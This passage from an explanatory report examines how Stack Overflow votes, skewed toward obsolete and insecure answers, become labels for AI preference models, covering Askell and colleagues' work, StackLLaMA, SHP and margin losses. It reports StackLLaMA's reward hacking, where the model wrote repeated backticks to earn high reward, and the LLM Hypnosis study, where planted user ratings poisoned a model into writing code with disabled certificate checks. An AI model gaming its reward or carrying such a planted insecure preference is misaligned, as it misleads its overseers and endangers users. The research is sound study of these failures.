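Only the second pair could be evidence that voters reward confident error. In the first, the author had good reason to be sure and the voters had good reason to agree. Correcting training labels by counting recent votes more heavily could fix the first pair, but it would do little for the second if voters are still making the same mistake.

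Dates also don't always show whether an answer became obsolete or was already wrong when posted. The Hadoop code in the 2009 answer presumably had its race condition from the start, although Hadoop's programmers did not fix it until 2013. Voters who approved the answer in 2009 were wrong, but they could hardly have known.

If older answers keep outranking newer ones, the label error is systematic. A preference model could learn to favour `print` without brackets, and a chatbot trained on its scores might then write outdated code. The effect on confident wording is less certain because it would depend on whether older answers are more firmly worded than the newer ones they outrank, which these studies did not measure.

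### The site's own remedies

In February 2021 Stack Overflow's staff began a project on outdated answers. In their satisfaction survey, 13.8% of users had named answer quality among their biggest frustrations. The next month the staff asked 963 users how often they saw various kinds of outdated accepted answer. The most common reply was "sometimes" for answers that no longer worked and for answers that worked but had a better replacement, and "rarely" for answers that now posed a security risk (Stack Overflow, 2021). The users also rated ten clues for recognising an outdated answer. They found comments and notices on the answer the most useful, and the total vote count the least.

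The first big change was to stop pinning accepted answers to the top, which users had requested since 2013, according to Meta Stack Exchange. Before making it, Stack Overflow staff ran a week-long test on questions where the accepted answer did not have the highest score. Half of the users saw the accepted answer first, and the other half saw the answers in order of score.

Without the pin, the share of users who copied from the top answer rose from 6.9% to 11.2%, while the share who copied from the accepted answer fell from 6.9% to 3.9%. The share who copied from or voted on any answer barely changed, from 20.3% to 21.1%. Users apparently found the highest-scored answer more useful, but part of the shift must come from position, since people copy what they see first. The test did not measure whether the copied code was correct or current. One user had pointed out, when the staff were planning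 the change, that the highest-scored answer can be outdated too.

The second change dealt with age directly. In June 2022 the site added an optional order called Trending, in which a vote loses half its value each year. As Stack Overflow (2022) describes it, each vote has the weight

(1/2)^(age in days / 365),

and an answer's Trending score is the sum of its weighted votes, with downvotes counted as negative. A hundred upvotes from four years ago add up to 6.25, so seven upvotes today outweigh them.

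The staff had tested four such formulas and chose this one because it did best on copying, on voting, and in a user survey. But the default order did not change, so most readers presumably still see answers ranked by lifetime votes. The displayed scores did not change either, so anyone who builds preference pairs from them gets the same labels as before.

Users disagreed about how well the sort order worked. One liked seeing modern JavaScript solutions move up past older ones. Others complained that it promoted newer answers that added nothing, and one saw an answer with 806 votes followed by one with 5. Users were still arguing about it in May 2025, in comments on starball's answer to *Do you agree with Gergely that "Stack Overflow is almost dead"?* A moderator said the order was horrible most of the time. Another user replied that it worked well on busy subjects, where outdated top answers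 are most common and there are enough recent votes to rank by.

Some habits of the site's users also make obsolete answers harder to fix. In a 2021 comment on the user discussion *Strategy for old technical questions having obsolete answers*, one person complained that other users rejected edits that updated an answer for new technology, and that they closed new questions as duplicates of the old ones.

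### Fewer people to replace old answers

All of these remedies need people to write new answers and vote on them, and the site now attracts far fewer new questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By May 2025 the monthly number of questions was as low as in 2009. It has dropped much further since, according to figures that Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took from the network's public database:

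| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and users have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably even steeper.

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). These users may be best able to recognise an obsolete answer and write a better one.

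The company rejects the idea that the site is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's senior vice-president of community as arguing that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The existing answers are still there, and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) points out that a count of new questions does not measure reading, editing or new answers to old questions.

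But an archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers needs upkeep as software changes. At the September rate, a year would add about 12,000 questions, or 0.05% of the total. These figures don't measure voting, but if it has fallen along with asking, a better answer posted now will take even longer to overtake an old one, and the Trending sort will have fewer recent votes to use. A newer copy of the site would then give a preference model mostly the same top-voted answers, and the software they describe would be a few years older.

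## Insecure code with higher scores than secure code

An obsolete command often fails with an error message, so the reader learns that something is wrong. Insecure code usually runs normally, and its fault matters only when somebody attacks it, so voters are unlikely to notice the fault by trying the code. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, found that insecure answers about Java had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones. These averages are misleading, and they are weaker evidence that voters prefer insecure code than they appear to be.

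### Labelling the answers

Chen and colleagues began with a copy of Stack Overflow containing more than 40 million posts. They kept answers to questions with relevant tags, such as "java" or "ssl", and used a program to pick out code that called a security library. That left 25,855 snippets, too many to read, so they kept only the 8,690 that closely resembled at least one other snippet.

They read all of these and compared them with a list of known mistakes, such as using a broken encryption method or writing a secret key into the code. They classed a snippet as insecure if it matched any item on the list, and as secure if it used a security library and matched nothing. The rest, almost two-thirds, had nothing to do with security. An answer counted as insecure if it contained an insecure snippet. There were 644 insecure answers and 785 secure ones, so 45% were insecure.

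"Secure" here means only that no rule matched, and an answer with several snippets had more chances to break a rule. The sample also consists of repeated code, and its answers had more views than those left out, so the 45% describes popular Java code rather than all security advice on the site.

### Making an error message go away

Code for secure connections was the worst category, with 355 insecure answers out of 505. When an app opens such a connection, the server sends a certificate, a digital document that links the server's name to its encryption key. The app checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate and that the name is right. If either check fails, the app reports an error and stops. Programmers often get this error when they connect to a test server whose certificate they made themselves.

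One popular fix replaces the certificate check with one that accepts every certificate. The error disappears and the connection is still encrypted, but the app no longer verifies which server it is connected to. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can present their own certificate and read everything the app sends, including passwords. A safe fix takes more work, because the developer has to configure the app to trust that particular server's certificate or get the server a certificate from a recognised authority.

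Both fixes remove the error the asker saw, so an asker who accepts the unsafe one is truthfully reporting that it worked. Chen and colleagues think many users voted for it because it is simple and stops the error, but they did not test this explanation.

The largest group of insecure snippets consisted of 32 near-copies of this code, and askers had accepted 13 of the answers. One answer warned readers not to use the code in finished software, six others had comments about the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning. Most of those 25 are probably confident errors, although the code met the needs of any asker who only wanted to get past the check on a private test machine.

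Voters had no correct alternative to Lundblad's Java code, but safe ways to handle certificates exist. If voters prefer an insecure shortcut to the safe fix, the label error is systematic, and a preference model can detect the shortcut in the text. It might then learn to reward convenient code, whether or not the writer sounds confident.

### Fourteen against five

Chen and colleagues compared the scores with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether a randomly chosen insecure answer tends to outscore a randomly chosen secure one. The test uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. The p-value was 0.97, which means that if the two groups were really alike, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 97% of the time. The test therefore provides no evidence that the typical insecure answer scored higher.

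A few very popular answers can raise the average score of insecure code above that of secure code. For example, suppose ten secure answers all score 5, while five insecure answers score 4, four score 6 and one scores 96. The insecure answers average 14 and the secure ones 5, but an insecure answer outscores a secure one in only half of the possible pairs.

Preference pairs like those of Wang and colleagues also use only the order of the scores, so the test is a better guide to the labels than the averages are. It is still imperfect because it mixes answers to different questions. Chen and colleagues do not report how often an insecure answer outscored a secure answer to the same question.

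| Kind of code | Share insecure | Average score (insecure / secure) | Average views (insecure / secure) | p-value for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections | 70% | 18 / 7 | 37,445 / 21,419 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 7 / 5 | 16,842 / 16,232 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 8 / 5 | 9,470 / 11,987 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (computing a fixed-length fingerprint of data) | 29% | 14 / 5 | 74,482 / 21,254 | 0.26 |
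| Random numbers | 48% | 21 / 1 | 56,700 / 1,031 | 0.04 |
| All | 45% | 14 / 5 | 36,580 / 18,713 | 0.97 |

Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones in every category, so the popularity of certificate problems doesn't fully explain the overall gap. But the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) only for random numbers. That category had about 30 answers, and with five categories tested, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

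### Age and exposure

Older answers have had longer to collect votes. Insecure answers outnumbered secure ones in 2008, 2009 and 2011, and secure ones were the majority in all other years up to 2017. Some early answers are obsolete because they recommended methods that experts later abandoned, but accepting every certificate was never safe.

Chen and colleagues tested age separately and found that insecure answers were only slightly older than secure ones. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure answer, the insecure one would be older about 53 or 54% of the time. A difference that small can't explain much about the scores of typical answers, but it could affect the average scores if the few insecure answers with huge scores were also among the oldest.

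Exposure probably matters more, since pages with insecure answers had nearly twice as many views on average. Dividing average score by average views gives 0.38 net votes per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones, which shrinks the gap from almost threefold to about 1.4 times. This calculation is rough because views are counted for the whole page, not for each answer, and a few popular pages dominate both averages.

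The effect of views on scores is also hard to separate from the effect of code quality. A common error message brings many people to a page, and the problem behind it may have a tempting shortcut. The researchers suggested age as one reason for the gap, but their comparison of scores did not control for age or views. A better test would compare secure and insecure answers posted on the same page at about the same time.

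### Acceptance, reputation and copying

Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so acceptance revealed almost nothing about security.

Reputation was slightly more informative. Users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site calls trusted users, had written 208 of the answers, and 71 (34%) were insecure, compared with 47% of everyone else's answers. (Elsewhere the paper gives 26 out of 72, or 36%, for trusted users.) People can earn points in one subject and then answer questions about another. One Android expert with 17,700 points had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing that they were unsafe.

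Insecure code was also repeated a little more often. Groups of similar insecure snippets averaged 3.8 members, and secure groups averaged 3.0. The researchers found no user who had set out to mislead people. Some users pasted the same code under many questions, which can earn them reputation even when the code doesn't quite fit the question.

Fraunhofer AISEC's page *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* describes an earlier study by Chen's co-author Felix Fischer and a different group of colleagues. It reports that 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps contained security-related code from Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Most of the matches were with code in questions, not answers, and a single snippet that accepts every certificate appeared in about 180,000 apps. The figures don't measure how people vote on answers.

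That study also compared scores and found that insecure answers averaged slightly lower than secure ones, 4.4 against 4.8. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison covered a narrower set of snippets. The conflicting result is still a reason to doubt that voters generally favour insecure code.

### Weaknesses in C and C++ code

Programs in C and C++ manage the computer's memory directly, so small mistakes can crash them or let an attacker in. In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) scanned 646,716 snippets with Cppcheck, a tool that looks for known weaknesses without running the code. They ignored syntax errors, since snippets are often incomplete.

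The tool flagged 11,748 snippets, in about 2% of the answers. Just over half of the weaknesses in the latest versions of the answers were uses of something the program had never initialised. The researchers checked 100 warnings by hand and agreed with 85. The 2% is probably too low, because the tool can detect only 59 of the 89 recognised types of weakness in these languages.

The median score was 0 or 1 regardless of how many weaknesses an answer had, and the researchers concluded that score and number of weaknesses were not significantly correlated. Their p-value of 0.01 would normally count as significant, but in a sample of thousands even a tiny correlation can reach that level. They also found 73.4% of the weaknesses in answers that the asker had not accepted. This doesn't show that askers avoid weak code, because most answers on the site are not accepted.

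Users had never revised 69% of the flagged snippets. Of those they did revise, a third ended up with fewer weaknesses and about 15% with more. The researchers then proposed fixes to 40 answers, and the answers' authors or moderators approved 25. Moderators rejected most of the others, often because they thought the correction belonged in a comment or a new answer.

### Repeating the studies on newer data

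Users keep adding and editing answers, so a result from 2018 may no longer hold. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six security studies with newer copies of the site, and four of them gave significantly different results.

| Finding | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets with weaknesses | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Share of those snippets never revised | 69% | 80.6% |
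| Insecure accepted answers (C, C++ and Android) | 1.67% | 7.72% |
| Insecure answers not accepted (C, C++ and Android) | 1.99% | 6.61% |
| Accepted Python answers with insecure code | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Average rule violations per JavaScript snippet | 11.9 | 28.8 |

Some of these changes may come from the tools rather than the site. For C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of Cppcheck and had to leave out one of the original filtering steps. The extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* reports that the weakness behind more than half of the original warnings disappeared, while a nearly identical one, the use of a variable with no starting value, became much more common. It seems more likely that the tool had renamed the fault than that programmers had stopped making it.

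The figures for accepted answers come from a different tool, DICOS, which looks for signs of security fixes in an answer's editing history. When Jallow and Bugiel checked its warnings on the newer data by hand, only 11% were correct, compared with 91% in the original study. The rise from under 2% to about 7% is therefore unreliable. In both rounds, though, DICOS was about as likely to flag accepted answers as the others, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for Java.

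The Python result is more reliable, because Jallow and Bugiel had the original code and reproduced the original numbers before moving to newer data. The share of accepted answers with insecure code fell by more than three-quarters. As in the original study, writers with high reputations were no less likely to post insecure code. The JavaScript violations were mostly style problems, such as missing semicolons, and have little to do with security.

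Both studies that held up were about Java encryption code, and one was the Android study. Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun its method, so they traced 2,370 of its labelled snippets and read users' edits from 2016 to 2023. Users had fixed nine of the roughly 687 insecure snippets, or about 1.3%. This check could not detect changes in newly posted code, but it shows that insecure Java snippets rarely improve once posted.

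The six studies did not include Chen and colleagues' comparison of scores, so the averages of 14 and 5 still describe the site as it was around 2018. Users rarely fix insecure code, so a later copy of the site used to train a preference model would probably still contain most of the same insecure answers.

### Votes cast to mislead

All of these votes were presumably honest, but people could also vote for insecure code on purpose, hoping that a model will learn from it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. The simulated attacker was an ordinary user who could write questions and rate the replies, but could not directly edit the replies or the training data.

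After training on a mixture of ordinary and planted ratings, a small open model wrote insecure code in most of the open-ended coding tests. The planted fault was a disabled certificate check, much like the one in the copied Java answers. The model's results on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities might have missed the problem. Planting false facts was harder. The model often picked them in multiple-choice tests but seldom repeated them in free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it something new.

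The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do this through Stack Overflow. The researchers used small models and could not test commercial developers' safeguards. They also trained the models directly on the ratings, without a separate preference model. On Stack Overflow, an attacker would need accounts with enough reputation to vote, and other users could vote the other way. But many answers have a score of 0 or 1, so a few votes can determine which answer in a preference pair is labeled better, and it's impossible to tell from net votes alone why people cast them.

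## First preference models trained on Stack Exchange votes

Training preference models on Stack Exchange votes goes back to 2021, when Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were looking for ways to need fewer human judgements collected specifically for training. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so a developer may have only a few thousand comparisons for a given task. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would learn more from a small set of paid comparisons if it had already learned from votes.

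### From upvotes to labels

Their rule gives each answer the score

log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

An answer with negative votes scores −1. "Upvotes" presumably means net votes, since an answer can't have fewer than zero upvotes. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions whose answers all had the same score, and ended up with 5.8 million training pairs and 59,000 test pairs.

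A base-2 logarithm rises by 1 whenever its input doubles, so acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. Two invented pairs show the effect:

| Pair | Answer | Upvotes | log2(1 + upvotes) | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obsolete | 500 | 8.97 | yes | 10 |
| 1 | Newer and correct | 60 | 5.93 | no | 6 |
| 2 | First answer | 3 | 2.00 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | Second answer | 4 | 2.32 | no | 2 |

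In the first pair, the label favours the obsolete answer. That answer would win 9 to 6 even without the acceptance mark, but the mark adds a point, which raises the number of upvotes the newer answer would need to win from 724 to 1,448. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no asker who moved the mark after a complaint that an answer was obsolete, so the extra point will usually stay where it is.

In the second pair, one person's judgement outweighs the vote. Wang and colleagues use only net votes, so they would give this pair the opposite label. Neither label is clearly more trustworthy, though a lead of four votes to three is very little evidence.

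Voters can also overrule the asker. The accepted Server Fault answer with about ten more downvotes than upvotes would score −1 and rank below any answer with at least as many upvotes as downvotes.

Rounding excludes some pairs of answers with similar vote counts. Unaccepted answers with 45 to 89 upvotes all score 6, so the rule never pairs them with each other. But answers with 0, 1 and 2 upvotes score 0, 1 and 2, so a single vote can decide the label at the bottom of the scale.

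### Three stages of training

Askell and colleagues trained their preference models in three stages:

1. A language model learns to predict text, from 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The model trains on public preference data, mostly votes. This is preference model pre-training.
3. The model trains on a much smaller set of judgements for the task at hand.

Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the pairs for the second stage. The researchers also made 1.1 million pairs from upvotes on Reddit comments and 1.4 million from Wikipedia's editing history. When a Wikipedia editor had undone suspected vandalism, the researchers labelled the restored text as better than the version it replaced.

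The third stage used tasks that had little to do with Stack Exchange. In one, the model had to choose which of two summaries trained workers had ranked higher. In HellaSwag, it had to pick the most sensible continuation of a described event. Five more tasks tested moral judgements.

The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With only 500 pairs in the third stage, models above about a billion parameters were clearly more accurate if they had been through the second stage first. Small models did not seem to gain anything. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit to the larger models was smaller.

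A model that judges summaries better after training on programmers' votes must have learned something fairly general. Another experiment suggests that what it learned may not depend much on voters ranking answers correctly. The researchers replaced the less popular comment in each of their Reddit pairs with text from a language model, so that the pairs contrasted human writing with machine writing. Pre-training on these pairs helped more than pre-training on the original votes did, both on HellaSwag and, by a smaller margin, on summaries. Part of the advantage is probably because the wrong choices in HellaSwag and many of the summaries are also machine-written. Results on the moral tasks were mixed.

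So the gains in the third stage are poor evidence about the quality of the vote labels. Votes could teach a model both to recognise relevant, fluent text and to prefer old code, and the summary task would test only the first.

### Binarisation

The researchers got better results when they did not ask the model to rank the two answers directly. They turned each pair, in which A was better than B, into two new ones:

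GOOD:A > BAD:A

BAD:B > GOOD:B

*Binarisation* turns each ranked pair of answers into two new pairs, which doubles the size of the dataset. Each new pair contains the same answer twice, once with the word GOOD in front of it and once with BAD, and the model has to give the higher score to the version with the right word. It never compares the two original answers with each other. Compared with training on the original ranked pairs, binarisation raised accuracy in the third stage by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000.

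The result surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that ranked pairs teach the model a detailed ranking of quality, which a new task may contradict, so the model has to unlearn the old ranking before it can learn the new one. Training the model only to separate good from bad leaves it with less to unlearn.

They tested this idea on artificial data. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order, which served as the true ranking. They made four scrambled versions of it by swapping randomly chosen combinations 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. Each model trained first on one scrambled ranking and then on the true one. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed to learn the true one. With enough scrambling, models did worse than if they had skipped the first stage. A model that had first learned only which combinations belonged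 in the top half did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled ranking.

Binarisation doesn't correct labels, so a model can learn to prefer obsolete or confident answers from binarised pairs just as it can from ranked ones. That preference might be easier to remove afterwards, though.

### Trivial features

The preference loss described earlier, which pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's, did not work well alone. Models that used only this loss in the second stage did better than untreated models when the third stage was very small, but fell behind them as it grew. The researchers had more success when they added a second loss, which trained the model to predict the text of the better answer word by word:

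total loss = preference loss + prediction loss on the better answer.

Prediction alone gave about the same results as skipping the second stage, so the benefit came from the combination.

Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only to rank tends to pick up "trivial" features, such as text length or how often certain words occur, which help to guess which answer got more votes but are little use for other tasks. Having to predict the whole answer would force the model to pay attention to what the answer is about. The researchers did not measure which features the models used, so this explanation is a guess.

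If the guess is right, it supports the third link in the argument, that a preference model trained on votes learns whatever surface features correlate with them, which could include confident wording. The remedy would offer limited protection, though, because a model can predict the text of an obsolete answer well, and the added loss trains it to do so whenever that answer won.

### Correctness left untested

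The researchers never tested whether the vote-trained stage made a model favour wrong answers. None of their third-stage tasks paired a popular wrong answer with a correct one. The tasks also didn't test how a model scores hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer, although the researchers' definition of an honest AI system includes being right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

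They had a suitable measure of correctness in the same paper. For a different experiment, they collected about 500,000 Python functions with automatic tests, had language models write new versions, and ran the tests to see which versions worked. They then trained preference models on pairs of working and failing code, without using votes. They could naturally have extended this by checking whether a model trained on Stack Exchange votes preferred the working code, and how that changed after the third stage.

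That code experiment also tested best-of-N selection. The researchers generated up to 100 versions of each function, picked the one the preference model scored highest, and checked how often it worked. For some models, the success rate stopped rising and then fell as the number of versions grew. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a faulty version that the preference model scores too highly. This happened even though the labels came from running the code, so accurate labels don't fully prevent the problem.

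### StackLLaMA

Anthropic did not publish a vote-trained model that outsiders could examine. In April 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, released one called StackLLaMA, along with the code and a guide to the whole process. It was a demonstration, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The engineers trained it in three steps:

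1. They continued LLaMA's ordinary training on text from Stack Exchange, so that it learned to write answers.
2. They trained a reward model on 100,000 preference pairs, labelled with Anthropic's scoring rule. They took at most ten pairs from any one question.
3. They trained the language model against this reward model with RLHF.

According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, all three steps used the same template, which contains only the question and the answer. The reward model's input therefore lacked the dates and comments that might have shown an answer was obsolete.

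The reward model agreed with the label on 67% of 50,000 held-out pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and the engineers pointed out that the task is hard for people too. But agreeing with the label can mean picking the wrong answer. If the label favours an obsolete answer with 500 upvotes, a model that prefers the correct newer answer is marked wrong. An overall figure like this can also hide a preference for confident errors over hedged correct answers, as the invented votes in the first section showed.

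The reward model's stated aim was to identify popular answers, those that "would have been rated more highly" on Stack Exchange, according to *Llama-se-rm-peft*, the description Hugging Face published with it. The description also advises users to check answers against other sources. *StackLLaMa* (Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, 2023), the description of the finished model, warns that the model may give incorrect or misleading answers, for reasons that include biases in the training data.

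### A reward for code marks

In some training runs, the reward suddenly shot up. When the engineers looked at the model's answers, they found mostly three backticks, the marker for the start or end of a code block, repeated over and over. Answers with code usually rank higher on Stack Exchange, and the reward model had learned to give the backticks high scores. The language model then learned to get a high reward by writing backticks without any code.

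This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward model can learn a feature voters prefer and that RLHF can then exaggerate the feature until it is useless. Here the feature was code. The voters' preference was reasonable, since answers with code often are more useful than answers without it. It became a problem only because the reward model scored the presence of code, a sign of a good answer, separately from the answer's substance.

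The reward model could also favour confident wording, but the backticks don't prove that it does. The engineers did not report how it scored hedged answers. If it did favour confidence, that would be much harder to notice, because a firmly worded wrong answer looks normal, unlike a page of backticks.

Length is a less conspicuous example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined RLHF in three settings, one of which used Stack Exchange upvotes, and found that reward scores correlated strongly with answer length. In the other two settings, rewards for answers of a given length hardly rose during training, and most of the overall gain came from longer answers. This fits Askell and colleagues' suspicion about trivial features. But a long answer may be long because it is thorough, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the reward is misplaced.

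StackLLaMA's engineers saw the backtick problem only rarely, and they relied on a penalty to contain it. During RLHF the model's actual reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL(x, y),

where *r* is the reward model's score. *KL* measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. For a single answer, the engineers estimated it as the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become. The number β sets how much the movement costs.

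How well the penalty limits the effect of a mild bias depends on β. If training continues until no further gain is possible, each answer's probability ends up proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose again that a model starts out giving a hedged correct answer nine times in ten and a confident error once in ten, and that the reward model scores the error 0.5 higher. The error's share then rises from 10% to only about 15% with β = 1, but to 58% with β = 0.2. A developer who sets β low to get more improvement from the reward model therefore also gets more of its mistakes.

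Like StackLLaMA, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's *Reinforcement Learning for Question Answering in Programming domain using Public Community Scoring* was a small project. They used Stack Overflow scores to train a model with 125 million parameters, and report that it performed comparably to a version about twenty times larger. They also found that standard linguistic measures are of limited use for judging answers about programming. This makes gains like theirs hard to interpret, since an answer can read like a good one and still contain code that fails.

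### Reddit votes and posting time

Neither Anthropic's scoring rule nor Hugging Face's use of it corrects for the extra years older answers have had to collect votes. Stanford researchers found a simple way to limit that effect in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a set of 385,000 preference pairs from 18 Reddit communities on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law.

SHP includes a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one was posted no earlier than the other. A comment that got more votes despite being posted later must have overcome a disadvantage. When the older comment has more votes, it is impossible to tell whether it is better or was just visible for longer.

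On Stack Overflow, the rule would discard the earlier example in which an old Python 2 answer outscores a newer Python 3 one. If the newer answer had overtaken the older one, the rule would keep the pair, and its label would be correct. The rule removes many of the labels that favour obsolete answers, but it also discards every pair in which an early answer is ahead because it is better.

The rule does not address wrong answers that are posted later and win because they sound more certain. It may also introduce a small bias, because the preferred comment is almost always the later one. People who reply late can write "as others have said" or correct an earlier comment, and a model could learn to favour such phrases.

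The dataset's description lists other limits. The preferred comment is "not necessarily the more factual one", and most comments cite no sources. Reddit scores are public, so early votes can influence later ones there too. A later comment has to overcome an early lead to enter the dataset, but once it is ahead, the same effect can widen its margin.

The Stanford researchers also found that training on fewer, clearer pairs can work better than training on more pairs. For the cooking community, they trained one model only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with at most five pairs from each post. It was more accurate on most of the test pairs than a model trained on all the pairs. This filtering should help with labels decided by a vote or two, but a popular wrong answer can also win by a wide margin.

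The larger preference model, with 3 billion parameters, matched voters' preferences on 72.8% of test pairs, and a model a quarter of the size matched them on 72.0%. Models trained on one community predicted votes poorly in an unrelated one. Voters apparently reward different things in cooking advice than in advice about cars.

### Does later training remove the inherited errors?

StackLLaMA went straight from votes to RLHF, with no stage in between to correct the voters' mistakes. In Anthropic's scheme, the third stage could correct mistakes learned in the second. Researchers dispute how much it corrects, because the experiments so far support both sides.

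Later training will probably override earlier training where the two openly disagree. The models that had learned a scrambled ranking of letter pairs could still learn the true one, though they needed more examples. Models trained first on Stack Exchange votes and then on paid workers' judgements of summaries still learned what the workers liked. Except in the smallest models, their predicted probabilities were realistic. For example, summaries given a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred about 70% of the time.

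But in the letter experiment, the later data covered the same combinations that the earlier data had scrambled. A few thousand judgements about summaries may not include a single pair that contrasts Python 2 with Python 3, or a safe certificate check with an unsafe one, in which case nothing in the new data directly contradicts the old preference.

The invented weights from the first section show what can happen in that case. Suppose the votes have taught a model to add 1 to an answer's score for being correct and 1.5 for being confidently worded. Experts then compare answers that are all confidently worded. The 1.5 cancels out of every comparison, so training changes only the weight for correctness. For a hedged correct answer to outscore a confident error, that weight must rise above 1.5, which happens if the experts choose the correct answer more than about 82% of the time. If they choose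 it 88% of the time, the weight rises to 2 and the hedged correct answer wins by 0.5. If they choose it 80% of the time, the weight rises only to 1.39 and the confident error still scores higher.

If its labels are accurate enough, the new data can correct the ranking without changing the model's bias toward confident answers. That bias will still decide the outcome wherever the model can't tell which answer is correct. Real models don't store correctness and confidence as two separate numbers, so training on summaries also changes parameters the model uses to judge code, and may accidentally strengthen or weaken an old preference.

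One of Askell and colleagues' results suggests that traces of the second stage remain. Models that used only the preference loss in that stage eventually did worse than models that skipped the stage. If the third stage had completely overwritten the second, the two groups should have performed equally well. The third stage's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was also a tenth of the second's, so its changes were gentler.

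*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) offers more recent evidence from a different stage of training. It compared reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers trained their own reward models on both, with identical preference data and settings, and varied the source and amount of data to see whether more of it would remove the differences. They describe the inherited biases as durable. The result shows that preference data can leave an earlier inclination in place. It doesn't directly show that errors learned from votes survive, because these biases were differences in values that came from the original language models.

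The new judgements also have to be better than the votes. When Askell and colleagues asked paid workers to compare their chatbots, the workers preferred a 13-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion one 66% of the time, but a 52-billion one to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the narrower margin on the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Workers who miss a difference like that may also miss a bug in a well-written answer, and their judgements would then do little to correct the votes in the third stage.

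## Adding believable wrong answers to the training pairs

A developer who doubts the votes can add training pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately wrong. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). They trained one preference model on Stack Exchange votes alone, and others on the same votes plus several kinds of constructed pair. On pairs of machine-written answers, the votes-only model matched human judges' preferences 38.3% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the model trained on every kind of pair matched them 66.8% of the time.

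The details of the experiment mostly suggest a cause other than the votes having taught the first model to reward false answers. That explanation seems plausible because some of the added pairs set a true answer against a fluent false one.

### The margin loss

The votes came from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, and the main models had only 220 million parameters. Rosset and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a *margin loss*:

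loss = max(0, m − (r_better − r_worse)).

The margin m is the lead the better answer must have. If m is 1 and the better answer leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. Once the lead reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair stops changing the model.

For a pair labelled by votes, the margin depends on the ratio of the votes:

m = log10(votes for the better answer / votes for the worse answer).

An answer with ten times as many votes as the other in its pair must score 1 point higher, while an answer with three votes must score only 0.18 points higher than one with two. Constructed answers have no votes, so pairs that include them use a fixed margin of 0.25. A true answer therefore has to outscore a false one by only as much as an answer with 16 votes has to outscore one with 9.

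When labels disagree, this loss gives a different result from the Bradley-Terry loss. In the invented example from the first section, voters preferred a confident error to a hedged correct answer 62% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry loss gave the error a lead of 0.5. If all those pairs had a margin of 1, the average margin loss at a lead of d would be 0.62(1 − d) + 0.38(1 + d), or 1 − 0.24d, for d between 0 and 1, and it would be lowest at d = 1. The error would therefore lead by the full margin, even if voters preferred it only 51% of the time.

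### Five kinds of added pair

| Kind of pair | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | The one with more votes | The one with fewer votes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to a similar but different question |
| Sourcing | ChatGPT's answer, written with web search results | A weaker answer written without them |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer | A corrupted version of its sourced answer |
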